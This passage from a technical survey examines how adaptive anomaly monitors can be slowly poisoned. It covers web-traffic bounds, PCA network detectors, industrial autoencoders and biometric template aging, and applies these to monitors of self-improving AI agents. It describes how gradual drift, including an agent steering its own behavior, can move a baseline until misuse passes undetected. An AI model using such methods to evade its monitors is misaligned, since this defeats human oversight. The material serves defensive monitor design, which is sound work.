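Until the rule takes effect, the monitor rejects at most a share α of the honest points. Losing them can reduce the backward pull to 1 − α times its full strength. The rejected points may also be the ones farthest back. The accepted points then no longer balance around the original center, which adds α(1 − ν) to the forward push. For ν = 0.05 and α = 0.01, the bound is about 0.063, compared with 0.053 if the monitor never rejects an honest point (α = 0).

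A monitor will hardly ever update if the limit on its false-positive rate is too low, but an attack can succeed without reaching the limit if it is too high. For their web traffic, Kloft and Laskov chose a limit of 0.5 percent for a monitor that started with a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent. They also suggest caching new data, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the rate, and only then updating the baseline. A good estimate needs many examples known to be harmless. Their experiment used 500 held-out requests, so the limit amounted to two or three false alarms.

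Whether the rule works also depends on the shape of the accepted region. Moving a sphere in any direction excludes some honest points, which raises the false-positive rate. The tool-call monitor has only an upper limit, so if someone pushes its baseline upward, the limit rises too, and honest tasks averaging 20 calls trigger fewer alarms. The false-positive rate would fall while the monitor lost its ability to detect misuse, so the rule would never stop the updates.

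### How the bounds did on real web traffic

Kloft and Laskov recorded ten days of web requests at the Fraunhofer Institute FIRST in Germany and randomly drew 2,950 of the 145,069 requests as harmless data. They used 69 samples of 20 known exploits from Metasploit, a toolkit for testing defenses, as harmful data. The monitor represented each request by the three-byte sequences it contained.

Kloft and Laskov first let the attacker control all the new data. The monitor started with 250 harmless requests and dropped the nearest stored point at each update. Depending on the exploit, the attacker had to add between 2 and 35 percent of the starting number of points, or at most 88, before the monitor accepted the harmful request. The center moved at about half the rate that the simple window formula gives. They attribute this to the approximations needed to turn ideal points into valid web requests.

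They then calculated the share of traffic that an attacker would need when honest requests were also arriving. They placed a sphere around 1,000 harmless requests, setting the radius to flag 0.1 percent of harmless traffic, and measured how far outside it each exploit lay. Solving the cap for ν gives the critical share, D/(1 + D), below which the expected displacement never reaches the exploit. The table gives the results for 8 of the 20 exploits, averaged over ten repetitions.

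| Exploit | Distance outside the sphere, in radii | Critical share of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| ALT-N WebAdmin Overflow | 0.058 | 5.5% |
| AWStats ConfigDir Execution | 0.067 | 6.3% |
| Barracuda Image Execution | 0.073 | 6.8% |
| PHP Include | 0.097 | 8.8% |
| Pajax Execute | 0.107 | 9.7% |
| Edirectory Host | 0.153 | 13.2% |
| PHP XML RPC | 0.172 | 14.7% |
| IIS 5.0 WebDAV | 0.179 | 15.2% |

Only the exploits in the first five rows have a critical share below 10 percent. The other 15 fall between 13.2 and 15.2 percent. On a site that receives a million requests a day, an attacker would have to send at least 55,000 of them, and Kloft and Laskov think this could take too many resources on busy sites. On a site with 1,000 requests a day, 55 would be enough for the easiest exploit. Kloft and Laskov don't consider a limit on the attacker's share of traffic sufficient by itself, so they add the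 false-positive rule.

Simulated attacks matched the predictions closely. For the WebDAV exploit, whose predicted critical share was 15.2 percent, the attack failed when 14 percent of the traffic was hostile and succeeded at 16 percent. For the WebAdmin exploit, whose predicted critical share was 5.5 percent, it failed at 4.5 percent and succeeded at 6 percent. These two exploits are a good test of the formula because they are the farthest and nearest of the 20. In every run, the harmless requests came from the same fixed pool, as the model requires. The experiments therefore confirm the formula on realistic data, but they don't test whether a baseline holds up when harmless traffic also changes.

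### Honest behavior that moves

A self-improving agent breaks the assumption that honest points stay centered on the original average. If its honest behavior moves m radii toward the harmful point and settles there, and the monitor keeps accepting it, the same balance of pushes and pulls gives an expected displacement of up to m + ν/(1 − ν). An attacker with a small share still can't hold the baseline far from current honest behavior. But the guarantee doesn't limit m, so it no longer limits how far the baseline can end up from where it started.

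When honest tasks in the tool-call example grow from 20 calls to 34, the stored mean rises with them, so the monitor misses the misuse even without an attacker. If 5 percent of the tasks are hostile, they raise the mean by at most another 0.6 calls.

For the same reason, the bounds don't limit undirected drift. The model treats every point that an attacker didn't choose as honest, so the baseline follows the agent's behavior as it worsens.

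Restoring a safe state can also go wrong. If honest behavior changes suddenly, the false-positive rate jumps, and the rule restores the original baseline. That baseline flags most of the new behavior too, so the rate stays over the limit and the baseline is effectively frozen.

If the operator instead measures false positives on stored examples of earlier honest behavior, those examples will fall outside the sphere when it follows the agent to a new level, and the rule will again treat honest adaptation as an attack. Kloft and Laskov's model has one safe state and no procedure for approving a new one. That is reasonable for a web server whose traffic varies around a stable average, but for an agent that is supposed to change, whether to approve a new safe state is the most important decision.

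These bounds also assume a fixed radius, so none of them covers a monitor that adjusts both its baseline and its threshold to recent behavior. Kloft and Laskov expected operators to set the radius by hand after looking at false alarms. They warned that attackers could also poison a radius that updated automatically, a weakness that SRI had listed for NIDES.

### When the monitored agent supplies most of the data

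The cap rises slowly while the hostile share is small and very fast once it is large:

| Hostile share ν | Cap on expected D | In the tool-call example |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.053 | 0.6 calls |
| 20% | 0.25 | 3 calls |
| 50% | 1 | 12 calls |
| 90% | 9 | 108 calls |
| 99% | 99 | 1,188 calls |
| 100% | none | no limit |

A busy website receives requests from many unrelated visitors, whose traffic pulls the average back, but an agent's baseline usually comes from its own runs. If the agent itself is steering its behavior, or an outsider has planted something in its memory that affects every run, then nearly all the data is hostile and the cap is useless.

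An outsider who influences only some tasks is a less extreme case. In the experiments by Mao and colleagues, the attacker supplied nine of the 21 tasks. That share would give a cap of 0.75 radii, several times the distance to any of the web exploits. Even this cap could be too low, because the saved procedures also affected tasks that the attacker hadn't supplied.

The cap can grow without limit because the sphere moves with the baseline, so each accepted hostile point lets a later one lie slightly farther out. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) also study a learner that estimates an average from a stream of data while an attacker watches and adapts. But in their model, hostile points must lie within a fixed distance of the true honest average, wherever the current estimate is. With their basic update rule, the expected shift then can't exceed that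 distance times ν, the hostile share. This cap is close to the moving sphere's when 5 percent of points are hostile (0.05 instead of 0.053), but only a tenth of it at 90 percent (0.9 instead of 9).

Bose and colleagues compute upper bounds on the long-run damage that any adaptive attacker can do to a learner that estimates averages or trains a simple classifier, and they use these bounds to choose safer settings for the learner. In tests on image classifiers with 1 to 5 percent hostile data, none of the attacks they tried did more damage than the bound. But like the simple calculation above, their analysis assumes a constant hostile share and a fixed distribution of honest data. To enforce a fixed distance from the honest average, an operator has to know that average. If the agent is changing, the operator has to rely on an old estimate or make a new one from data the agent has produced.

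The false-positive rule could in principle limit even an attacker who supplies nearly all the data. In Kloft and Laskov's model, honest points average out at the original center, and none lies more than one radius from it. If the sphere moves by more than about 1.01 radii, it must exclude over 1 percent of these points, because otherwise their average would be shifted in the direction the sphere moved. A 1 percent limit on false positives would therefore stop the attack at about that distance, whatever share of the data is hostile. But this works only if the operator has a sample of honest behavior that is still representative and that the attacker can't influence. When the agent is the only source of data, the operator may have only a stored sample from before the agent changed.

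If all the data is hostile, the remaining limit is on how fast the center can move. Under the window formula, it can move by at most r/n per accepted point, which is 0.6 calls per task in the example. Ignoring random variation, the monitor will adapt to any steady climb slower than that without raising an alarm, however far the climb goes. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) derives an exact boundary of this kind for monitors that recalibrate themselves, and shows that a monitor can certify an agent as clean however large a fault has accumulated.

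The same work presents Hong's robot experiments as an example of this effect. That seems only partly right, since Hong's monitors had frozen baselines and so can't have missed the drift by adapting to it.

*From Admission to Invariants* (Fernandez, 2026) gives an example in which all the data comes from the drifting agent. A simulated agent chose among six permitted tools. Between the first 50 and the last 50 of 300 steps, the share of read and query calls fell from 72 to 26 percent, while write and send calls rose from 20 to 70 percent. A checker that tested each action against fixed rules found no violations. A monitor that compared the mix of tools with the first 50 steps detected the change. Across all of Fernandez's experiments, such a monitor detected drift between 9 and 258 steps after it began. His proof that detection takes a limited time requires a reference that never updates.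 If the monitor had averaged the later steps into its reference, the reference would have moved toward the drifted behavior, with no other data to correct it.

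## Experiments on slowly poisoned intrusion detectors

The designers of early adaptive detectors knew that users could gradually retrain their own profiles. SRI listed this as a weakness of its NIDES detector. *The Frog-Boiling Attack* (Chan-Tin, Heorhiadi and colleagues) cites a 1987 paper by Dorothy Denning as one of the earlier accounts of such attacks. Denning devised the model behind IDES, SRI's detector before NIDES. Researchers have since measured how well slow poisoning works, and the results depend heavily on the detector.

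### A traffic monitor and one bad week

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, studied a published method for detecting denial-of-service attacks, in which someone floods a target with traffic. They tested it on data from Abilene, the backbone of a US research network with 12 access points. Traffic could take 144 routes, one for each combination of entry and exit point. The monitor received only the total traffic on each of 54 links, measured every five minutes, and not the amount on each route. Most links carried traffic from several routes.

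The method uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions along which data vary most. On Abilene, four directions captured most of the variation in link traffic. The monitor treats variation along these directions as normal and raises an alarm when the remaining variation, called the residual, is too large.

Suppose a network has two links whose traffic normally rises and falls together. Plotted against each other, the readings lie near a line at 45 degrees, and the residual is a reading's distance from that line. A flood that adds 10 units to the first link alone leaves a residual of 10 × sin 45°, or 7.1. If poisoned training data tilted the line to within 20 degrees of the first link's axis, the same flood would leave a residual of 3.4. A monitor with a threshold of 5 would catch the flood before the tilt and miss it afterward.

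The attacker in these experiments tries to cause such a tilt before launching a flood. He can add traffic at one entry point but can't delay or remove anyone else's. Because PCA picks out the directions in which traffic varies most, irregular extra traffic along one route can pull the learned directions toward that route. The monitor then accepts large swings there as normal, including the flood.

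Nelson gives the fullest account of the tests. The researchers trained the monitor on one week of traffic from August 2004 and tested it on the next. They chose these weeks because the monitor performed best on them. In the test week, they simulated a flood on every route in every five-minute interval, for a total of about 290,000 floods.

With clean training data, the monitor missed about 4 percent of the floods. When the attacker increased the average traffic on the links along the route by 4 percent during the training week, the miss rate doubled. A 10 percent increase raised it to 24 percent. The group later reported a somewhat larger effect for the same 10 percent increase. Rubinstein, in *Secure Learning and Learning for Security*, reports a sevenfold rise in misses, and Nelson reports a rise from 3.67 to 28 percent.

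This attacker could see the current traffic on the link where he entered the network. Nelson also tested an attacker who knew the current and future traffic on every link and could add traffic to any link. With the same 10 percent increase, that attacker reached a miss rate of 38 percent. No real attacker would know that much, but seeing a single link was enough to reach 28 percent.

Setting a new threshold largely repaired Shire and Kim's frozen probes, but it wouldn't have repaired this monitor, because the poisoning damaged the monitor's ranking. When the attacker added 20 percent to the traffic, the monitor did little better than random guessing at any threshold, on average over the 144 routes.

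Detections and false alarms also fell together as the poisoning increased, so an operator would have seen only that the monitor was raising fewer alarms. Rubinstein and colleagues found that using more than four directions didn't protect the monitor either.

### Poisoning that grows from week to week

The monitor needs regular retraining because network traffic changes. In the group's longer experiments, it updated its baseline every week by retraining on the previous week's traffic, excluding every interval it had flagged. The attacker started with a small amount of extra traffic and increased it each week.

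Rubinstein and colleagues report that weekly increases of 5 percent gave the attacker a 50 percent chance of evading the monitor after three weeks. Nelson tried four rates of growth, both on this monitor and on ANTIDOTE, a more robust version that the group developed as a defense:

| Weekly growth | Floods missed by the PCA monitor | Floods missed by ANTIDOTE |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Rise over many weeks | Under 20% after ten weeks |
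| 2% | Over 50% after ten weeks | Under 20% after ten weeks |
| 5% | 50% after three weeks | Peak after a few weeks, then fall |
| 15% | Over 70% after three weeks | Peak after a few weeks, then fall |

Removing flagged intervals did little to protect the PCA monitor. Under the three slower schedules, it rejected only about 5 percent of the hostile traffic each week. Under the fastest, it rejected much more at first, but within about a month the accepted traffic had distorted the baseline enough to lower the rejection rate to the same level. This filtering became less useful as the attack progressed because it relied on the baseline that the attacker was moving.

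*Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* concludes that slow attacks need significantly less extra traffic and only moderately more time. That is clearly true of each weekly step, since the attacker had to raise traffic by about 18 percent to reach a 50 percent miss rate in a single week. But if three weekly increases of 5 percent compound, traffic ends up about 16 percent above its starting level, which is almost as much. On that reading, the attacker gains mainly by avoiding a sudden jump. An operator who compared each week only with the one before would see increases of 5 percent and miss the 16 percent rise from the original level.

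The multi-week tests used simulated traffic with daily and weekly cycles, random noise and occasional harmless spikes, but no long-term change. The researchers had six months of real Abilene traffic, but the data varied so much that the monitor often performed badly from one week to the next even without an attacker. Nelson couldn't tell whether other networks vary as much.

He argues that steady traffic is the best case for the monitor, so a monitor that fails there should also be vulnerable in practice. This is a good argument that slow poisoning is possible on a real network, but a weaker guide to how long an attack would take, because real changes in traffic could speed up or hinder the attack. The trouble with the real data also matters for rebaselining in general, because weekly retraining is meant to keep a monitor up to date and here it often failed to, even when all the change was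 ordinary.

Some of this weakness may be specific to PCA. Ringberg, Soule and colleagues, in *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection*, examined a week of traffic from Abilene and from Geant, another backbone network, and concluded that PCA is difficult to tune well. Even in Nelson's clean data, the monitor was very vulnerable on two routes between Chicago and Los Angeles, because their ordinary traffic already lay close to the directions the monitor treated as normal. The exact miss rates are therefore weak evidence about other detectors.

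### What robust statistics recover

In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) kept the monitor's general design but changed its statistics. Ordinary PCA measures variation by variance, which squares each reading's distance from the mean, so a few extreme readings can greatly affect the directions it finds. ANTIDOTE instead uses the median absolute deviation, which is the median of the readings' distances from their own median.

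Take the readings 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14. Their mean and median are both 12, their standard deviation is about 1.6, and their median absolute deviation is 1. If an attacker changes the last reading to 100, the mean rises to 29.2 and the standard deviation to about 40, but the median stays at 12 and the median absolute deviation stays at 1. An attacker has to control half of the readings to push the median absolute deviation arbitrarily far.

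ANTIDOTE centers the data on a kind of median, then searches for the directions in which this robust measure is largest. Nelson found that changing only how the monitor learned its baseline would have caused too many false alarms, because the original threshold formula greatly underestimated the spread of the new residuals. ANTIDOTE therefore sets its threshold from the median and median absolute deviation of the residuals, and it assumes a distribution in which large values are more common than under a normal curve.

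In the one-week attacks, ANTIDOTE missed about half as many floods as the PCA monitor at any given level of poisoning. When the attacker added 10 percent to the traffic, ANTIDOTE's trade-off between detection and false alarms stayed close to ideal. It did better than PCA on most of the 144 routes, and both worked very well on the routes where PCA did slightly better.

On clean data, ANTIDOTE performed slightly worse than PCA overall, though it was much less vulnerable on the routes between Chicago and Los Angeles. With only 5 percent extra traffic from an attacker, it already outperformed PCA. Its slightly worse performance on clean data is a minor drawback for a network that expects attacks.

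The multi-week results are even more encouraging. Under the two faster schedules, ANTIDOTE detected more and more of the hostile traffic as it grew and kept it out of the next week's training data. Its miss rate then fell while the attack was still going on. ANTIDOTE's robust statistics helped least under the two slower schedules, where it rejected only about 9 percent of the hostile traffic and its miss rate kept rising slowly, although it seemed to level off eventually.

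These tests may also make ANTIDOTE look stronger than it is, because the researchers didn't design an attack against it. The attacker who knew the traffic on every link was the most successful against PCA but the least successful against ANTIDOTE. Nelson explains that this attack was close to optimal against PCA but not against ANTIDOTE. The crudest attack, which used no information about traffic, worked about as well on ANTIDOTE as on PCA. An attacker who knew that the operator had switched to ANTIDOTE might do better than either of these attackers.

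Robust statistics also don't show who caused a change. They move little when a minority of the data changes and a lot when the majority does. In the tool-call example, suppose a growing share of the agent's tasks averages 34 calls, while the rest still average 20. When 10 percent of tasks have changed, the median has moved less than the mean, to 20.6 compared with 21.4. When 60 percent have changed, the median has moved more, to 30.2 compared with 28.4.

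This rule works better for a backbone network, where one attacker is unlikely to supply most of the traffic, than for an agent that produces all of its own data. It would also delay adaptation to a legitimate improvement that at first affected only a few tasks.

### Removing suspicious training data

Another defense is to clean the data before the monitor learns from it. The weekly retraining experiments show why a monitor shouldn't rely only on its own alarms to do this. Nelson studied an alternative, called Reject On Negative Impact, that removes a training example if learning from it makes the detector worse.

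He tested it on SpamBayes, an email filter that learns which words are typical of spam. If the filter learns to treat messages full of ordinary words as spam, it starts blocking legitimate mail. According to Rubinstein, such messages raised the filter's false-positive rate to 40 percent when they made up only 1 percent of its training data.

Nelson applied the defense to training inboxes of about 1,000 messages, again with 1 percent hostile messages. It caught and removed all of these broad attacks, and the filter's accuracy improved dramatically. With no attack, the defense still discarded 2.8 percent of the legitimate messages and 3.1 percent of the spam. A filter with plenty of mail to learn from can usually tolerate that loss. For a monitor learning a new kind of honest behavior, the loss could do more harm if the discarded examples were mostly the new ones.

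The defense did much worse against attacks designed to block one particular legitimate email. It saved some of the targeted messages, but most of these attacks still succeeded. This isn't surprising, since a training message that affects only one later email hardly changes the filter's overall accuracy.

A gradual drift attack is likely to cause the same difficulty, because a test that checks one step at a time may never find any harm. Nelson's spam experiments didn't test attacks that grew over many rounds of retraining, so this is an inference. The defense also needs a reliable way to judge whether the detector has become worse, which for spam means a set of correctly labeled messages. An equivalent set for a self-improving agent would be harder to assemble.

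### Outlier filters in a network of computers

Slow poisoning can also defeat a system in which most participants are honest. Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues tested this on a network coordinate system in the original version of *The Frog-Boiling Attack*. Such a system gives each computer a position in an imaginary space, so that the distance between two positions estimates a message's round-trip time between the two computers. File-sharing programs can use these estimates to find nearby partners without measuring the delay to every other computer.

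In the system they studied, each computer regularly contacts a few others, asks for their positions and measures the delay. If the delay is longer than expected from the distance between their positions, the computer moves its own position away from the other's, and if the delay is shorter, it moves closer. A hostile computer can therefore mislead its neighbors by reporting a false position.

Earlier researchers had proposed outlier filters as a defense. One filter compared each new report with those a computer had recently accepted, and another checked how quickly the reported values changed. The computer ignored any report that failed either test and left it out of the filters' history. The filters stopped hostile computers that reported random positions. But they judged new reports against ones they had already accepted, so they had the same weakness as the traffic monitor.

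Chan-Tin and colleagues ran the system with these filters on PlanetLab, a testbed where they expected to use about 400 computers. They measured the relative error, the difference between the estimated and actual delay divided by the actual delay. Without attackers, the median error was 0.11. When 5 percent of the computers were hostile and reported positions that changed in small steps, the median error was 0.28 after two hours and 0.57 after 14.

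For comparison, the researchers had hostile computers report random positions to a version of the system without filters. The median error never rose above about 0.23, even though 11 percent of the computers were hostile. The slow attack thus did more harm to a network with filters than a crude attack by twice as many computers did to a network without them.

The attack used small steps but did not take long. In the later, extended version of the study, Chan-Tin and colleagues note that each hostile computer had been contacted only twice by the two-hour mark and ten times after 14 hours. Limiting the size of each update therefore doesn't guarantee operators much time to notice an attack.

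The filters could make matters worse for a victim. Once an attack had moved a computer far enough from its correct position, honest computers treated its reports as outliers and ignored them. The victim still accepted reports from the honest computers, which pulled it partly back. The filters correctly detected that the victim's position was unusual but did not identify who had caused the change.

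The extended study also tested two stronger defenses. The first used trusted computers that communicated only with one another, so attackers couldn't influence them. They determined the settings of a filter that the other computers used to check whether a reported position fitted a computer's previous path. The attackers still split the network into two groups. The median error barely rose as this happened, so an operator who watched only that measure would have had little warning.

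This defense failed because the trusted computers gave the filter a protected standard for how much a position could change at once, but no protected record of where each computer should be. Small changes could therefore keep adding up. An agent monitor with a protected threshold could fail in the same way if its baseline were still rebaselined on recent behavior.

The second defense, a reputation system called Veracity, used other computers as witnesses to a reported position. Each computer accepted the report if most witnesses calculated an error below a fixed limit. This also failed to stop the attackers from splitting the network, because their reports stayed below the limit, and agreement among witnesses helps little if they all use a test that lets small errors accumulate.

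Chan-Tin and colleagues conclude that neither statistical filters nor reputation can secure a network coordinate system on its own. They expect the attack to work on other network coordinate systems, since all of them have to adjust when network conditions change. Their experiments support this conclusion well for network coordinates, but whether it extends to other adaptive detectors depends on how freely an attacker can shape the data. The evidence from industrial plants is more mixed.

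### Detectors in industrial plants

Industrial control systems use sensors and computers to run equipment such as pumps and valves. An attacker who takes over a sensor might report that a tank is nearly empty when it is full, so that the controller keeps filling it until it overflows. Many detectors look for such attacks by learning how a plant's sensor readings normally depend on one another. For example, if the water level falls while the pumps are filling the tank, something is probably wrong.

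Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, tried to poison a detector of this kind. The detector used an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it from the compressed version. An autoencoder trained on normal readings should reconstruct similar readings accurately and make larger errors on unusual ones. The detector raises an alarm when the errors are too large. Operators periodically retrain it on new readings that haven't triggered an alarm, because pumps, sensors and processes change over time.

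The attacker in the study knew everything about the detector, including its weights and when it would retrain. He could send false readings from a compromised sensor, but the controller and the detector had to receive the same readings. He wanted the detector to accept one planned attack after retraining. He also wanted the poisoned readings to stay below the alarm threshold and ordinary readings to cause no false alarms.

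Using artificial data, Kravchik and Shabtai could hide only a limited range of attack types and sizes. They then tested SWaT, a widely used dataset from a water-treatment testbed, and the detector resisted poisoning for all ten attacks relevant to their question. They suggest that neural-network detectors in physical plants are more robust to poisoning than those for images or malicious software.

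This is the best evidence here that an adaptive detector can withstand slow poisoning, and it is stronger because the attacker had detailed knowledge. But it comes from ten attacks on one plant, and the researchers tried only two poisoning methods, so another might succeed.

The physical setting probably helped too. Detectors of this kind rely on a plant's normal behavior being fairly predictable, because the plant has to obey the laws of physics. An attacker who changes one reading has to keep it consistent with the others or risk an alarm. AI agents have fewer such constraints. A task may take 20 tool calls or 34, and no physical law connects that number to the files the agent reads or the messages it sends.

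An extended study by Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, added two real-world benchmark datasets and a simulation of the Tennessee Eastman process, a chemical plant that researchers often use to test control systems. It also tested whether poison made for one neural network would work on others with different settings or designs. The study reached a less reassuring conclusion, presenting its poisoning methods as effective on artificial data, real testbed data and the simulated plant.

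The ten failed attacks are therefore weak evidence that autoencoders in general resist poisoning. Resistance depends on the planned attack and the plant as well as the type of detector. To find out whether a particular monitor is safe, an operator would have to test it on the harmful behavior that matters most in that setting.

In the simulation, unlike in a fixed dataset, the plant's controller responded to false sensor readings, and its response changed other readings. This can expose the poison or weaken its effect. Poisoning an agent's baseline might have similar side effects if the altered behavior caused tasks to fail or users to complain, but not if the agent did its normal work and the harmful habit caused no visible trouble, as with the copied files in the tool-call example.

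Never retraining isn't a good option in these plants either. Kravchik and colleagues cite earlier work on two public datasets collected from the same testbed at different times. The testbed had changed so much in between that a detector trained on the older data was useless on the newer data. Retraining on the newer data solved the problem.

Kravchik and colleagues propose and analyze several mitigations, and their account of the attacker also rules out some simple ones. Keeping the retraining schedule secret may delay an attack, but a patient attacker can still succeed. Redundant sensors protect against accidental faults but not reliably against deliberate tampering, because sensors that measure the same thing usually have the same location and protection, and often the same supplier. Two agent monitors that build their baselines from the same logs would have the same weakness, since anyone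 who could shape those logs could shift both baselines at once.

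## How biometric templates age and how people are re-enrolled

Biometric templates usually last much longer than the baselines of industrial detectors, and many systems keep the same template for years. To re-enroll someone, an official typically checks the person's identity and captures a new sample to replace the old template. Some systems instead update the template automatically, which has the same risks as any adaptive baseline.

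### Enrollment, matching and two kinds of error

At enrollment, a camera or scanner captures a sample, and software turns it into a template, a set of numbers that describes the face, finger or iris. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) calls the stored templates and their accompanying details a gallery. When the person returns, the software computes a similarity score between the new sample and the template, and accepts the person if the score reaches a threshold.

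A false rejection turns away the right person and corresponds to a monitor's false alarm. A false acceptance lets in someone else and corresponds to a missed attack. Biometric researchers often call a false rejection a false negative, even though a monitor's false alarm is a false positive.

*Template Aging Phenomenon in Iris Recognition* (Fenker, Ortiz and Bowyer, 2013) defines template aging as a rise in the error rate with time since enrollment. Scores can fall for years without much effect on errors if they start well above the threshold. Suppose a group's scores against their own templates are normally distributed with a mean four standard deviations above the threshold. If aging lowers the mean by half a standard deviation, false rejections rise from 0.003 to 0.023 percent, which few people would notice. If the mean starts only two standard deviations above the threshold, the same drop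 raises false rejections from 2.3 to 6.7 percent.

Even the change in scores is hard to measure, because people differ in how well they match and in when they come back. Suppose a system measures the distance between samples, so a lower number means a better match. One person visits in years 0, 1 and 2 and gets distances of 0.20, 0.21 and 0.22. Another visits in years 3, 4 and 5 and gets 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12. Both people's matches worsen by 0.01 a year, but a single line fitted through all six points falls by 0.023 a year, as if matches were improving. The large studies from Michigan State University and NIST avoid this error with multilevel (or mixed-effects) models, which allow each person a separate starting level and trend.

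### How long fingerprints and faces last

In *Longitudinal study of fingerprint recognition*, Yoon and Jain (2015) analyzed the fingerprints of 15,597 people arrested repeatedly in Michigan, each with at least five sets of prints taken over five years or more. The similarity between two prints from the same finger fell significantly as the time between them grew, while similarity scores between different people hardly changed. Recognition accuracy at normal operating thresholds still remained stable for up to 12 years, the longest gap in the data. This result is much less certain when either print is of poor quality, as one would expect if the scores of poor prints start closer to the threshold.

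Older studies are less consistent. Praprotnik (2016), in *The Impact of Template Aging*, describes a study of 6,000 people over three years in which scores declined slightly for the right index finger and not at all for the left. Another study, of records from the German federal police, found that the false-rejection rate doubled over ten years. If the rate started at a hypothetical 0.1 percent, it would still be only 0.2 percent a decade later. An operator deciding when to replace a template needs the error rate itself. Harvey, Campbell and Adler (2018), in *Characterization of biometric template aging*, accordingly define the permanence of a biometric by the change in its false-rejection rate.

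Face templates age faster. MSUToday (2017), Michigan State University's news site, reports that Lacey Best-Rowden and Anil Jain studied repeated police photographs and found that software could still recognize 99 percent of faces after up to six years, after which accuracy began to drop. The 99 percent figure assumes a threshold at which the software wrongly accepts one impostor in 10,000.

In *Face Recognition Performance Under Aging*, Deb, Best-Rowden and Jain (2017) tested two commercial programs on 147,784 photographs of 18,007 repeat offenders, taken over an average of 8.5 years per person. At the same false-acceptance rate, one program could verify 99 percent of people for up to 8.5 years and the other for up to 10.5 years, so the usable life of a face template depends partly on the software.

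NIST's tests support this on a larger scale. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, enrolled the earliest photograph of each of 3.1 million adults, then searched for them using 10.3 million newer photographs taken up to 18 years later. Misses increased steadily with time for every program, but the most accurate programs missed fewer people after 18 years than moderately accurate ones did after four. Aging of up to 18 years reduced accuracy more than expanding the gallery to 12 million people did for every program.

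This means an agency can sometimes make an old enrollment last longer by changing the software. If the agency has kept the original photograph, the new software can compute a new template from it, much as Shire and Kim could set a new threshold because they had kept the original requests. But the photograph still shows a younger face, and slides by Grother with test results up to 2026 list long-term aging among the remaining causes of error, along with very poor images, injuries and children's faces.

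Most of the photographs in these studies came from people with repeated arrests. NIST notes that drug use can speed up changes in a face, so faces in the general population might age somewhat more slowly. But police photographs come from a controlled setting with an attendant present, and recognition from a border kiosk or a webcam is harder even before faces age.

### Typing rhythms age within weeks

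Some systems recognize people by the timing of their keystrokes, a habit that changes with practice. *Performance Evaluation of Biometric Template Update* (Giot, Rosenberger and Dorizzi, 2012) describes keystroke templates as aging quickly. The study used recordings of 51 people who each typed the same password 400 times over eight sessions. The first session supplied the template, and 30 percent of the later samples came from impostors.

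Their system updated its templates during use, but its error rate still rose from session to session. They never ran it without updates, so their results can't separate aging from faulty updating. They do show how easily the choice of summary can hide a decline. They summarized the same scores in three ways: separately for each session, as a running average over all sessions so far, and as a single figure for the whole period.

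Suppose the error rate climbs from 10 to 22 percent over seven test sessions, by two points each time. The running average climbs only from 10 to 16 percent, which halves the apparent increase. A single average for the whole period would be about 16 percent and would not show the increase. Similarly, if an agent changes every week, its monitor's average false-positive rate over the past year is a poor estimate of the rate today.

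### The dispute over the iris

The iris, the colored ring around the pupil, was supposed to avoid template aging. John Daugman, who developed the standard method of iris recognition, described its texture as unchanging over a person's life, so one enrollment might last forever. His method turns the texture into a string of bits and compares two strings by their Hamming distance, the share of bits that differ. Two images of the same eye usually differ in few bits, while images of unrelated eyes differ in nearly half.

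A group at the University of Notre Dame challenged this. *Template Aging in Iris Biometrics*, by Baker and Bowyer, found that false rejections were at least about 50 percent more common when the two images were taken years apart than when they were taken close together. *Empirical Evidence for Increased False Reject Rate with Time Lapse* (Baker, Flynn and colleagues, 2011), a related report published by NIST itself, found an increase with all three programs tested, at every feasible threshold. In 2012, Samuel Fenker and Kevin Bowyer reported that the false-rejection rate rose by 153 percent over three years in images of 644 irises.

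Government agencies that relied on iris recognition asked NIST to investigate aging. For its 2013 report, IREX VI, NIST used logs from NEXUS, a program that lets frequent travelers cross the Canada-US border more quickly. NIST found no evidence of widespread aging. Biometric Update's *Iris recognition not affected by ageing* quotes the report's finding that the mean and variance of the scores were constant for up to nine years. NIST estimated the aging rate from 7,876 travelers, according to Deb and colleagues.

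The two groups' estimates are far apart:

| Estimate | Rise in Hamming distance per day | Rise over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Notre Dame, time only | 0.000035 | 0.128 |
| Notre Dame, allowing for differences in pupil size | 0.000014 | 0.051 |
| NIST, from NEXUS logs | 0.00000078 | 0.003 |

NEXUS accepts a traveler when the distance is below 0.27. In Notre Dame's simple model, the average distance starts at 0.127, so it would reach 0.27 after about 11 years. At NIST's rate, that would take about 500 years. Neither extrapolation is a serious forecast, but an agency would plan regular re-enrollment if it believed the first and not if it believed the second.

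NIST attributes the gap mainly to pupil dilation. A wider pupil compresses the iris, which changes the bits even though the tissue stays the same. In Notre Dame's images, the median dilation (the pupil's size relative to the iris) dropped by 0.09 between the spring and fall of 2009, probably because of different lighting. Images taken in different years therefore tended to differ in dilation. In their 2015 reply to critics, *IREX VI: Mixed-effects Longitudinal Models for Iris Aging*, Grother, Matey and Quinn argue that a change of lighting could have produced the 153 percent increase within minutes.

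This explanation holds up well but isn't complete. Grother and colleagues cite a separate reanalysis of the Notre Dame images by Mehrotra and colleagues, who agreed that false rejections had increased but attributed this mainly to blur, noise, obstruction and dilation. But in *Comments on Iris Template Aging and IREX VI*, presented at a NIST conference, Bowyer gave figures in which allowing for the difference in dilation removed only 60 percent of the trend. NIST answers that the effect of dilation isn't linear, so a simple correction leaves some of it behind.

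In *Critical examination of the IREX VI results*, Bowyer and Ortiz (2015) objected, among other things, that NIST had included both time and pupil dilation in its model. Pupils shrink with age, so adjusting for dilation might remove some real aging. This objection fails for NEXUS. Over ten years, the aging trend in dilation was only about a third of its ordinary variation between visits, and time and dilation were almost uncorrelated. When NIST left dilation out, its estimate of aging fell to roughly zero instead of rising, as the objection would predict.

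### What a log of accepted samples hides

A more serious objection is that the NEXUS log records a distance only when the system accepts the traveler. It therefore contains no false rejections, the errors that template aging is supposed to increase.

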